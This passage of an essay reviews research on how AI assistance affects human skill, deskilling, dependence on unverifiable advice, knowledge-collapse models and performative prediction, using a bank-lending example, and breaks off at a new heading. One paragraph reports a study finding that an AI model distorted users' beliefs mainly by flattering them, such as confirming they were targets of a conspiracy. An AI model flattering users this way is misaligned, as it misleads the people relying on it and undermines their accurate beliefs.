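Randomised experiments are better at isolating the effect of AI, but most of them last an hour or less. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. They then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Among the 305 people analysed in the first experiment, those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped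 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout. The gap in problems solved was 0.45 standard deviations.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with a chatbot could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the unassisted group and only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group. The second experiment screened people with a short test beforehand. Among the 585 who remained, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% solved, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third experiment, with 168 people and reading-comprehension questions, found a larger gap, with 76% against 89% solved and 8% against 1% skipped.

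How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so their characters may explain part of this difference.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the experiments probably detected missed practice and less willingness to struggle. If these continued for years, they could lead to a lasting loss of skill.

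A study of logic puzzles comes closer to testing an ideal goal-free tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 adults to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone. For the next twenty minutes, two of the three groups could buy help from a simulated assistant, and then everyone worked alone again. The assistant was always right, and each request revealed the position of one object.

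Every group improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. These differences are weak evidence of harm, since even the largest, between no help and cheap help, was significant only at the 10% level on a one-sided test. At the end the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

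People who spent more time thinking before asking for help improved more, but how often they asked did not predict their improvement. One extra minute of independent work, out of the twenty minutes, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. Wu and colleagues did not assign that time at random, so the reason may be that persistent people learn more. But if the link is causal, people can still learn while using a perfect assistant, as long as they try the problem first.

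In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. According to an account published by the AI company Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quiz gap was largest in debugging, or working out why code fails, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant, three of which preserved learning.

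The blog Engineer's Codex objects that the evidence for one of the successful ways of working came from only two participants, that the quiz didn't test writing code, and that a 35-minute tutorial can't show much about forming a skill. The last point is fair. The experiment showed that people learned less from a lesson with AI help, but not whether they would have caught up over a few months on the job.

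In longer lessons, the effect on learning also depends on the kind of help AI gives. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. A standard chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. According to Yao, a version that gave hints also improved practice scores, without lowering exam scores. The review also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them, and their performance rose by 0.98 standard deviations. A tool that only forecasts and recommends gives people finished answers, so it is more like the standard chatbot than the AI coach unless someone arranges to delay the answers.

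In the best experiment on working professionals, Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting tool and compared them over three months with others who did not have it. The Signal, an AI newsletter, reports a sample of 133 lawyers in 11 American firms. Under the registered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, raters were to score the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The tool improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety. When all the lawyers did a task without AI at the end, those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others.

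Three months of AI use did not weaken these lawyers' skills on average. But the lasting benefit went to the senior lawyers, who gained 0.45 standard deviations. Juniors showed no average gain, and more of them scored either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. We would expect this if people already need some skill to learn from a tool's output.

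Yao's data cover the longest period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't show who used AI, so Yao infers it from a pattern in how people practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users after ChatGPT's release, a pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

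That association was weaker and not significant among people who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was even associated with better team scores. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it to avoid practice. The data fit this interpretation, but they are correlational, and other things besides AI could make someone's practice look efficient.

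The evidence for never-skilling is better than the evidence for deskilling. Several experiments found that beginners learn less when a tool gives them answers, though the experiments were short. Evidence that experienced people lose a skill over months comes mainly from the contested colonoscopy study, and the senior patent lawyers improved. According to a study that Yao cites, call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during outages than they had before they started using it. About half of business leaders in a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues said they already see deskilling, but managers would have difficulty observing a loss that appears only when tools fail.

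### Why a firm lets its fallback skill go

A firm may foresee the loss of skill and still decide to accept it. Singh and colleagues model a firm that has a worker and an AI tool for two periods. The worker's skill $s$ is the share of the work that the worker can complete correctly alone. The tool's capability $\alpha$ is the share it completes correctly when it functions, and $\pi$ is the probability that it fails, in which case the worker does everything. The firm chooses the worker's engagement $h$, from 0 to 1, which is how much of the work passes through the worker's hands. If the worker is less skilled than the tool, engagement lowers output today, but it also affects tomorrow's skill:

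$$s_{\text{next}}=s+(1-\pi)\,[\,h(\varphi\pi+\gamma)-\gamma\,]\,(\alpha-s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is how fast unused skill erodes, $\varphi$ is how fast an engaged worker learns, and $\pi$ is how often the tool fails. Skill stays constant when engagement is $h=\gamma/(\varphi\pi+\gamma)$. In one of the paper's examples, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\varphi=0.5$. With those values, the required engagement is 57% if the tool fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. More reliable tools require more engagement because people in the model learn partly by handling failures.

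It also makes the skill less valuable to the firm. In the same example, the tool does 50% of the work correctly this year and fails 45% of the time, and the firm expects a failure rate of 35% next year. For a worker with a skill of 0.25, each extra unit of skill next year would bring in $3.65\times0.35\approx1.28$ of revenue, since skill earns money only when the tool fails. Building that unit costs 0.37 in lost output this year, so the firm will pay up to 0.91 for it in higher wages. The wage increase per unit of skill grows as skill increases, and it reaches 0.91 at a skill of 0.253. The firm sets engagement at 61%, which brings the worker to that level.

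Now suppose the firm expects the tool to fail only 30% of the time next year. An extra unit of skill then brings in about 1.10, or 0.73 after subtracting the lost output. With no engagement at all, the worker's skill falls to 0.21, and even at that level an extra unit costs 0.88 on the market, which is more than the 0.73 it brings in. So the firm stops engaging the worker, who loses about a sixth of their skill in one period.

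These failure rates are much higher than a bank would tolerate. The change is also abrupt. Engagement goes from full to none as the expected failure rate falls from 35.5% to about 34%, because wages in the example rise almost in proportion to skill. The direction of the change is more reliable than its speed, since Singh and colleagues prove that in their model, expecting fewer failures never leads a firm whose workers can't leave to engage a worker more. A rise in the tool's future capability makes no difference, since the worker's skill counts only when the tool is off.

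The firm in this example made no mistake, because fallback skill (the human ability needed when a tool fails or is given a case it can't handle) cost more than it was worth to the firm. That skill might be worth more to the public, especially if every bank makes the same calculation and their programs all fail in the same recession.

Competition for staff can change which workers keep their skills. If two firms must pay the same market wage for a given skill, workers will tend to prefer the job that builds more skill, so each firm can attract them by keeping them engaged in the work. A firm without a rival gets its fallback at the lowest cost by engaging its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least. A firm that has to compete for workers may do better by engaging those just below the tool's level, because this reduces output least and those workers value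 extra skill most. Investment can therefore shift from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. At the bank, this would keep experienced lenders in practice and do little for newcomers.

Worker mobility can also reduce total investment in skills. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, offering training attracts few of them, and the firm still loses the skill when they leave. In one of the paper's examples, two identical firms end up in different roles. One keeps its workers fully engaged and earns 7.47 per worker. The other engages none of its workers, benefits when trained workers move to it, and earns 7.73 per worker.

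Singh and colleagues summarise two related models, one of lost skill and the other of lost attention. In Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap" (2026), a decision-maker who plans ahead can rationally choose a level of AI use that lowers skill in the long run. In Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox, reliable AI makes it too expensive to motivate people to stay vigilant, even if their skills are intact. A bank might need both training, so that its lenders can still judge a loan, and bonuses for careful reading, so that they have a reason to open the file.

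Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, asks whether a lost ability would come back if people stopped using AI. In this model, $z$ is an organisation's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and $e$ is how much searching, diagnosing and testing its people still do. With the paper's illustrative numbers,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=4e\,z^2(1-z)-(1-e)\,z.$$

The first term represents rebuilding and the second represents decay. The square means rebuilding works better where there is already some capacity, such as mentors and established routines. Without AI, $e$ is 0.85, and AI use at intensity $a$ lowers it to $0.85-0.6a$. At an intensity of 0.5, the organisation keeps a capacity of about 0.71. At 0.6, no positive level is stable, and capacity declines towards zero. If the organisation then gives up AI, it recovers on its own only if its capacity is still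 above about 0.05. Below that, it has to rebuild capacity deliberately, for instance through apprenticeships.

With these numbers, an organisation would have to lose nearly everything before the damage became self-sustaining. The result also depends on the assumption that small remnants of a skill are hard to build on. Battu gives no measurements of this, but it seems plausible for skills people learn from each other. If AI instead leads people to explore more, for example by proposing rival hypotheses for them to test, capacity rises in the model.

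### Lost skills that do not matter, and how to keep the others

People have given up many skills without regret, and tools do not always erode the skills they assist. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, but the player still has to find the moves. Navigation systems take over more of the user's task, and Margondai and colleagues report that habitual use predicts worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

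Relying on AI advice can improve decisions overall even when it weakens people's skills. Suppose that a bank's loan officers judge 85% of loans correctly on their own, and that years of relying on an AI program reduce this to 75%. If the program is right 95% of the time and unavailable for 1% of loans, the bank decides about 94.8% of loans correctly, up from 85% without the program. Had the officers kept their skill, the figure would be only a tenth of a percentage point higher. This calculation assumes that the program's failures are brief and scattered. If the program became useless for a year, the bank would decide only 75% of that year's loans correctly.

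Institutions can guard against this loss of skill by requiring practice. Singh and colleagues list several methods: settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before newcomers can use the tool, access in stages, and rules that make people commit to a judgement before they see the tool's. The oil company Shell, for instance, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

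Such practice need not cost much or make the bank much less accurate. If lenders decided one file in ten alone, the bank's accuracy would fall by about one percentage point. If they instead wrote down their judgement on those files and then let the program decide, accuracy would not fall. At $30 a file, reading one in ten would cost an average of $3 a loan. The lenders could also immediately compare their judgement with the program's, which is more accurate. But lenders who learned only from that comparison would pick up the program's errors too, so they would also need to see which loans were repaid.

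A bank that requires its lenders to practice judging loans themselves pays for training that its rivals can skip, and those rivals can then hire its lenders away. A rule for all banks would remove most of that disadvantage. It's less certain that lenders would practice seriously, since one in a hurry could write down a guess and wait for the program's answer. Liu and colleagues doubt that changes on the user's side, such as tutoring chatbots or limits on use, will help more than slightly while instant answers remain available.

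### When a lost skill is lost control

A lender who can no longer work out compound interest by hand has lost a skill but no control, because any calculator can do it. People lose control when learning to work without a tool would take longer than they can manage without it. Suppose a bank could survive only three months without making new loans, and a lender takes three years to train. If none of the staff can judge a loan without its AI program, the directors cannot drop the program, whatever they think of its advice. They still have the legal right to drop it, but the supplier knows they won't.

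A second supplier would help with the price and the terms, but the bank would still depend on AI to make loans. Keeping a few people in practice would help more, because two competent lenders out of six could keep some lending going and teach the others. So a society needs only enough people who have each skill and could pass it on before the lack of it did serious damage.

The skill most worth protecting is probably the ability to judge whether an AI program is any good. A bank can replace a loan officer's forecasts with a program's, and later replace that program with another, but someone has to decide whether each replacement is better. A person who has never judged a loan has little to go on except the programs' records and other people's recommendations.

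## Dependence on advice that people cannot check

A lender who cannot judge a loan has to trust someone else's judgement, as everybody does about most things. Few people have tested the drugs they take. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that there is usually nothing wrong with this. If a patient has good reason to believe that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, the patient has good reason to accept it, even without understanding the evidence. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because people who insisted on working everything out themselves would hold fewer well-founded beliefs.

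Epistemic dependence here means relying on a source for one's beliefs without being able to tell when the source is wrong. A patient's dependence on a doctor does limited harm because other people can tell when the doctor is wrong. Another doctor may disagree, a pathologist may find the mistake, and a medical board can compare the doctor's results with those of colleagues. Deferring to a forecasting tool is therefore not a loss of control in itself, but it becomes one if such outside checks disappear when the tool replaces the expert.

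### When the expert is a tool

A second opinion is worth less if both advisers use the same tool. Suppose that two doctors are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and that their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If both instead take their answers from one program that is right 80% of the time, the figure stays at 80%. A second program helps only to the extent that its makers trained it on different evidence or in a different way. Doctors also share textbooks and fashions, but their opinions are partly independent because they have seen different patients.

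People can still check a tool by its record, and in one respect this is easier than checking a human expert, because anyone with the data can run a program on ten thousand old cases overnight. The bank can find out within a few years whether nine in ten of the firms given a 90% probability of repaying do repay. Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check. Distinguishing a true risk of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 outcomes, or about 400 years for a finance ministry that receives one forecast a year of the risk of a banking crisis.

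Where the record is too short to show whether the tool is accurate, someone who understands banking crises has to judge the forecast by its reasoning. If economists stop acquiring that knowledge because the tool's forecasts are better than theirs, the ministry will have no other source to consult. The forecasts may be excellent, as this inquiry assumes, but the ministry will no longer be able to confirm that they are.

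### How people defer in practice

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of deference to AI, looked for harm to individuals. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Like Hardwig, the researchers do not count deference as harm in itself. They count the loss of a skill as harm only if the person needed it to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values.

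Researchers can seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for people to hand over moral judgements or value-laden actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The researchers found signs that a person had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a person had acted in a way that did not fit their values in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

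The assistant most often distorted beliefs by flattering people, for example by confirming that they were the target of a conspiracy. A tool that reported only what the evidence supported would not do that, so much of this harm would not arise with an honest tool. But some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and sent the answer word for word, and they could do the same with an honest adviser. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, so user complaints are an unreliable warning.

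*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on whether people notice the limits of what they know. The 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. In the last experiment, some of them saw AI advice without having asked for it. When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 35% of the questions, while people who saw the advice declined 1%. The other four experiments, in which people chose whether to consult the AI, found similar drops, for example from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%.

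The researchers designed the experiments so that the advice was almost always wrong. When advice is good, it makes sense to answer more questions after reading it, so a drop in "I don't know" would prove little. Here, participants said "I don't know" less often even though the advice made their answers less accurate. Across the three experiments that scored answers, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

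Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, these incentives raised the share of right answers among people who saw the advice from 7% to 14%, and the share of questions on which they withheld judgement from 1% to 7%. At those rates, a person would still lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone without AI.

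These results do not apply directly to a calibrated tool, which would have attached a low probability to its guess about the turtle instead of stating it as fact. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people stop withholding judgement as much when the advice is usually right. But the experiments do show that many people fail to use their own knowledge, or their own ignorance, as a check on advice. A pilot by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, suggests that people may sense this. Its participants were more confident that an AI solution was correct than that they could prove it, especially on the hardest problem. However, the pilot had only 21 to 36 participants in each round and no control group.

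### A model of knowledge collapse

People could avoid all these mistakes and still lose the knowledge they need to check a tool. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show this with a mathematical model in which everyone uses AI rationally. The model separates general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of one person's circumstances. A lender, for example, needs general knowledge of how small firms usually fail and how the regional economy is doing, as well as specific knowledge of the firm that wants the loan.

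The paper is about "agentic AI", but the AI in its model has no goals and takes no actions. It gives each person a recommendation, which is a prediction of that person's circumstances with some random error. The errors are not biased in any direction, and everyone knows their typical size and weighs the advice accordingly. This AI is close to the honest, calibrated tool described in the ground rules, so the result applies to AI without goals.

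In each period, a new generation of people estimates one quantity that is the same for everybody and another that is different for each person. We can measure how well they know a quantity by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of their error. Let $X$ be the precision of general knowledge and $Y$ the precision of a person's knowledge of their own circumstances. The chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful is $G(X)$ for the first quantity and $G(Y)$ for the second, where $G$ rises from 0 towards 1. In the simplest version of the model, a person's payoff is

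$$G(X)\,G(Y)-\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $e$ is the effort the person puts into learning, and the second term is its cost. The two chances multiply because the two kinds of knowledge are complements. Knowing everything about one firm is useless to a lender who has no idea why firms fail. (The full model also allows general knowledge some value by itself.)

Effort produces two signals at once. The private signal improves the person's knowledge of their own case:

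$$Y=Y_0+\lambda e+\tau,$$

where $Y_0$ is what people know anyway, $\lambda$ is how much they learn from effort, and $\tau$ is the precision of the AI's recommendation. The public signal is a small contribution to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair one system, but a public account of the solution helps others for years. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit that person, so nobody makes an effort for its sake. General knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

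$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+k\,e_t}+\Sigma^2.$$

The term $k\,e_t$ is what the current generation adds, and $k$ is larger when more people pool what they learn. The term $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes in a generation. New diseases and new financial products make old knowledge out of date, so a community that stops learning will gradually know less about the current world, even if it forgets nothing.

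People increase their effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

$$\lambda\,G(X)\,g(Y)=e^{\alpha-1},$$

where $g$ is the slope of $G$. The slope gets flatter as $Y$ rises, so better AI advice reduces the benefit of learning. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because a person who understands how firms fail gains more from studying one of them. Knowledge therefore encourages the learning that maintains it. The same loop can also run downwards, with less knowledge leading to less learning.

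If people's effort responds strongly enough to its benefit and the AI is not too accurate, a community's general knowledge has three steady states: a high one, zero, and an unstable tipping point between them. A community that starts above the tipping point moves towards the high state, and one that starts below it drifts to zero. More accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the tipping point until the two meet. If the AI is more accurate than that, general knowledge falls to zero however much the community knew at the start. The AI's advice about individual cases is still as accurate as before, but people no longer have the general knowledge that made it useful.

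### One path to collapse

The following example illustrates this process with assumed values, not estimates: $\alpha=1.1$, $\lambda=10$, $Y_0=1$, $k=40$ and $\Sigma^2=0.2$. Without AI, general knowledge settles at 3.07. People put in an effort of 0.122, judge their own circumstances well enough 86% of the time, and succeed at the whole task 80% of the time. They then get an AI tool with a precision of 2. Even with no effort, it would let them judge their own circumstances well enough 92% of the time.

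| Generation | General knowledge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.07 | 80% |
| First with AI | 3.07 | 84% |
| Second | 1.91 | 76% |
| Third | 1.39 | 70% |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 64% |
| Sixth | 0.76 | 57% |
| Eleventh | 0.43 | 45% |

The first generation with AI cuts its effort by more than 99% and does better than any before it. It inherits the knowledge of people who had to learn for themselves, but passes on almost nothing new. The second generation succeeds less often than people did before AI, but is still better off counting the effort it saves. From the third generation onwards, people are worse off even counting the saved effort. No individual can improve this by studying harder, because one person adds a negligible amount to general knowledge.

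A weaker tool does less damage. With a precision of 1, knowledge settles at about 1.87 and people succeed 72% of the time. The threshold for certain collapse is a precision of about 1.16. A tool at that threshold would let people who made no effort judge their own circumstances well enough 86% of the time, which happens to match what people managed by their own efforts before AI. People's long-run payoff, after accounting for the effort they make, is highest with a tool whose precision is about 0.6. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under a mild technical condition there is always a best accuracy, beyond which more accurate advice makes people worse off in the long run.

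### How much the result depends on effort

The collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. In the model, the elasticity of effort is $1/(\alpha-1)$, and knowledge can get trapped at zero only if it is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the benefit of extra learning cuts effort by about a third. In the example above, the elasticity is 10, so the same fall cuts effort by about two-thirds.

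When little knowledge is left, maintaining the stock $X$ takes effort proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people make is proportional to $X$ raised to half the elasticity of effort. The threshold is therefore an elasticity of 4. Above it, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed, and knowledge disappears. Below it, there is no tipping point, and knowledge always recovers to a single positive level. But better AI still lowers that level, which approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect.

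Nobody has measured this elasticity, meaning how much less people learn as AI answers improve. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider it the most important unknown in the model and expect it to vary widely between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences, liability and reputations that keep them learning even when a machine answers well. Someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop learning at once. Kallel and El Louadi propose to estimate the response by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and measuring what their members contribute publicly. This would capture only the short-run response, while the collapse depends on habits that take much longer to change.

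Kallel and El Louadi make two broader objections. The first is that the model has a fixed list of what counts as knowledge, so it records the skills that AI makes obsolete but not new ones, such as judging a machine's output. The second is that people have predicted mental decline from new technologies since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful. The first objection is stronger. The historical record should make us less inclined to expect collapse, but as they acknowledge, writing and printing stored the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

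### Other sources of knowledge

The simplest version of the model also assumes that only people produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now part of what biologists know. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report.

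Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that adds to general knowledge, which they call synthetic data. They expect it mainly where a computer can check the results, as in games, algorithm design and formal proofs. A constant contribution $s$ from AI changes the law of motion to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+k\,e_t+s}+\Sigma^2,$$

and knowledge can then no longer fall to zero. Better personal advice still lowers the level at which it settles, as long as $s$ stays the same.

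How much this helps depends on $s$. In the example with a precision of 2, if AI supplied a twentieth of what people used to contribute, knowledge would settle at about 1 and people would succeed 63% of the time. If AI supplied just under two-fifths, they would succeed 80% of the time, the same rate as before AI, while making almost no effort. That community would have lost nothing by the model's measure, which is how often decisions succeed. But both its general knowledge and its personal advice would come from AI, so fewer people could tell whether either was sound, even if their decisions kept succeeding.

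Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people. Everyone in the model lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. In real communities, generations overlap, and some experienced people devote themselves to preserving knowledge and passing it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who help keep their grandchildren alive in the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's account of human evolution. AI advice does not reduce these experienced people's effort, because they were not working for the private benefit that it replaces. Mathematically, they add a constant to the public signal, as synthetic data does, so the trap at zero disappears.

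Robbins is right that this changes the model's most dramatic result. Many teachers, editors and senior doctors would go on teaching however good the tools became. But they could have few successors if newcomers rely on AI from the start and never learn the skills themselves, a problem known as never-skilling. Robbins proposes paid posts in which senior practitioners audit AI output and turn the errors they find into new standards. This would address part of the problem, but someone would still have to train the next people to hold those posts.

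### Evidence from public forums

Programming offers some evidence that AI may be reducing public contributions to knowledge. Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. Catrinescu reports in *The Capability Transfer* (2026) that the number was 3,862 in December 2025, 78% lower than a year earlier, and about 1,400 in July 2026. AI did not cause all of the decline, which began before language models as search engines and documentation improved. Kallel and El Louadi describe a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) that better isolates AI's effect. It found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

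This is good evidence that people ask fewer questions in public when a private assistant can answer them. It does not establish whether programmers as a community know less, because, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Some of those conversations may also reach AI developers as training data. Knowledge that moves this way survives, but other programmers can no longer read, dispute or correct it as they could on a public forum.

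There is less evidence about Wikipedia. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The evidence from either site does not test the later steps of the model, in which poorer general knowledge discourages learning and leads to worse decisions. Kallel and El Louadi suggest looking for a decline in the quality of AI advice itself, because they argue that AI draws on the same shared knowledge. That would be useful to measure, but it would not settle whether the original model is right, because in that model the accuracy of the advice stays fixed while people lose the ability to use it.

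### One adviser or several

Even if people keep contributing what they know, a single system that combines it all may give them back a distorted picture. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start from a standard model in which people repeatedly revise their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. They add an AI aggregator, which learns from everyone's beliefs and publishes a summary:

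$$a_{t+1}=\rho\,a_t+(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}.$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s belief at time $t$, $w_i$ is that person's weight in the training data, and $\rho$ is how much of the old summary the aggregator keeps. Each person then gives the summary some weight when forming their next belief. The aggregator has no goal, since it only computes an average.

People's beliefs already reflect the aggregator's previous summary, so it learns partly from its own output, and this feedback causes the problem. In a society divided into a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves, an aggregator that updates too quickly also amplifies any imbalance between the groups. Above a certain speed, practically no choice of training weights reliably improves people's beliefs across the range of societies the researchers consider, though some choices do when the aggregator updates more slowly.

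The researchers then compare one global aggregator with several local ones, each trained on the people who know most about its topic. A local aggregator can be an AI system, a newspaper or a professional body. Suppose that people in a large town know about health, people in a town half its size know about jobs, and people are three times as likely to be connected within their town as across towns. The correct belief on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. The table gives the beliefs that everyone eventually agrees on.

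| | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| One global aggregator | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.92 | 0.76 |

In this example, the aggregators replace half of their summary each period. The global aggregator weights both towns equally, and people give its summary half the weight when they form their beliefs. With local aggregators, people give 60% of the weight to the one that covers their own town's topic and 40% to the other. Giving the large town more weight in the global aggregator would improve beliefs about health but worsen beliefs about jobs. The researchers prove that replacing local aggregators with a global one always makes beliefs worse on at least one topic, because a single set of weights cannot favour different experts on different questions.

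A well-designed predictor could avoid some of this. It could learn who knows most about each topic and discount opinions that merely repeat its earlier answers, if it could recognise them. The model also makes people rather naive, since it counts even those who know nothing about jobs as having an opinion. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a global AI system would be. It is better evidence for keeping local newspapers and professional bodies, because a global system that drew away their readers would also remove the independent sources that people could check it against.

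### Deliberately blurred advice

If accurate advice discourages learning, a regulator could make the advice less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues propose "garbling", which means adding random noise to each recommendation. If the tool's precision is $\tau$ and that of the noise is $\kappa$, people receive advice with a precision of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{-1}.$$

Under the best policy in the model, the regulator first suppresses the recommendations completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers above the tipping point. The regulator then allows the recommendations again, but permanently caps their precision at the best long-run level.

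The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, describes this two-phase policy as necessary in general, but the paper it summarizes says a community can skip the moratorium if it still has enough general knowledge. In the numerical example, capping accuracy at 0.6 would be enough without a moratorium even for the sixth generation with AI, whose knowledge has fallen to 0.76, because the tipping point at that accuracy is only about 0.12.

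Blurring doesn't have to be deceptive, because the tool can accurately state how uncertain the blurred advice is. But it gives today's users worse advice for the sake of knowledge that will mostly benefit later generations. In the example, the first generation would give up a success rate of 84%, and under the cap the rate would eventually settle at 77%. Each of these users would do better with an unblurred tool, and a doctor with a sick patient would have a strong moral reason to look for one. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse and that governments would have trouble defining accuracy, let alone checking that other countries follow a cap. They think limits might work within particular professions.

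Rules that require practice, such as one making lenders judge some files before they see the program's forecast, would be easier to defend. In the model, such rules would keep part of people's effort from depending on how good the advice was. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum years of medical training already work this way.

The Stone Center, like Kallel and El Louadi, also recommends better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the model, pooling always makes people better off and raises the accuracy that AI can reach before knowledge collapses. But the gain is limited, because that threshold grows only with the logarithm of the scale of pooling once the scale is large. In the example, each tenfold increase in scale would eventually raise the threshold by only about 0.46, and it is far easier to improve a tool by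 that much than to find ten times as many people for a profession to learn from.

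## Accurate predictions that change what happens

Lenders act on a program's estimate of a firm's chance of repaying, and their actions can change that chance. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that charges an applicant more interest when a model gives a high risk of default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more such applicants default, and their defaults become training data for the next version of the model. A forecaster with no aims can steer events in this way because people act on its forecasts.

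Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. The change can also make the prediction less accurate. A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere and clear the road, and a prediction of crime may bring police who deter it.

### The feedback loop

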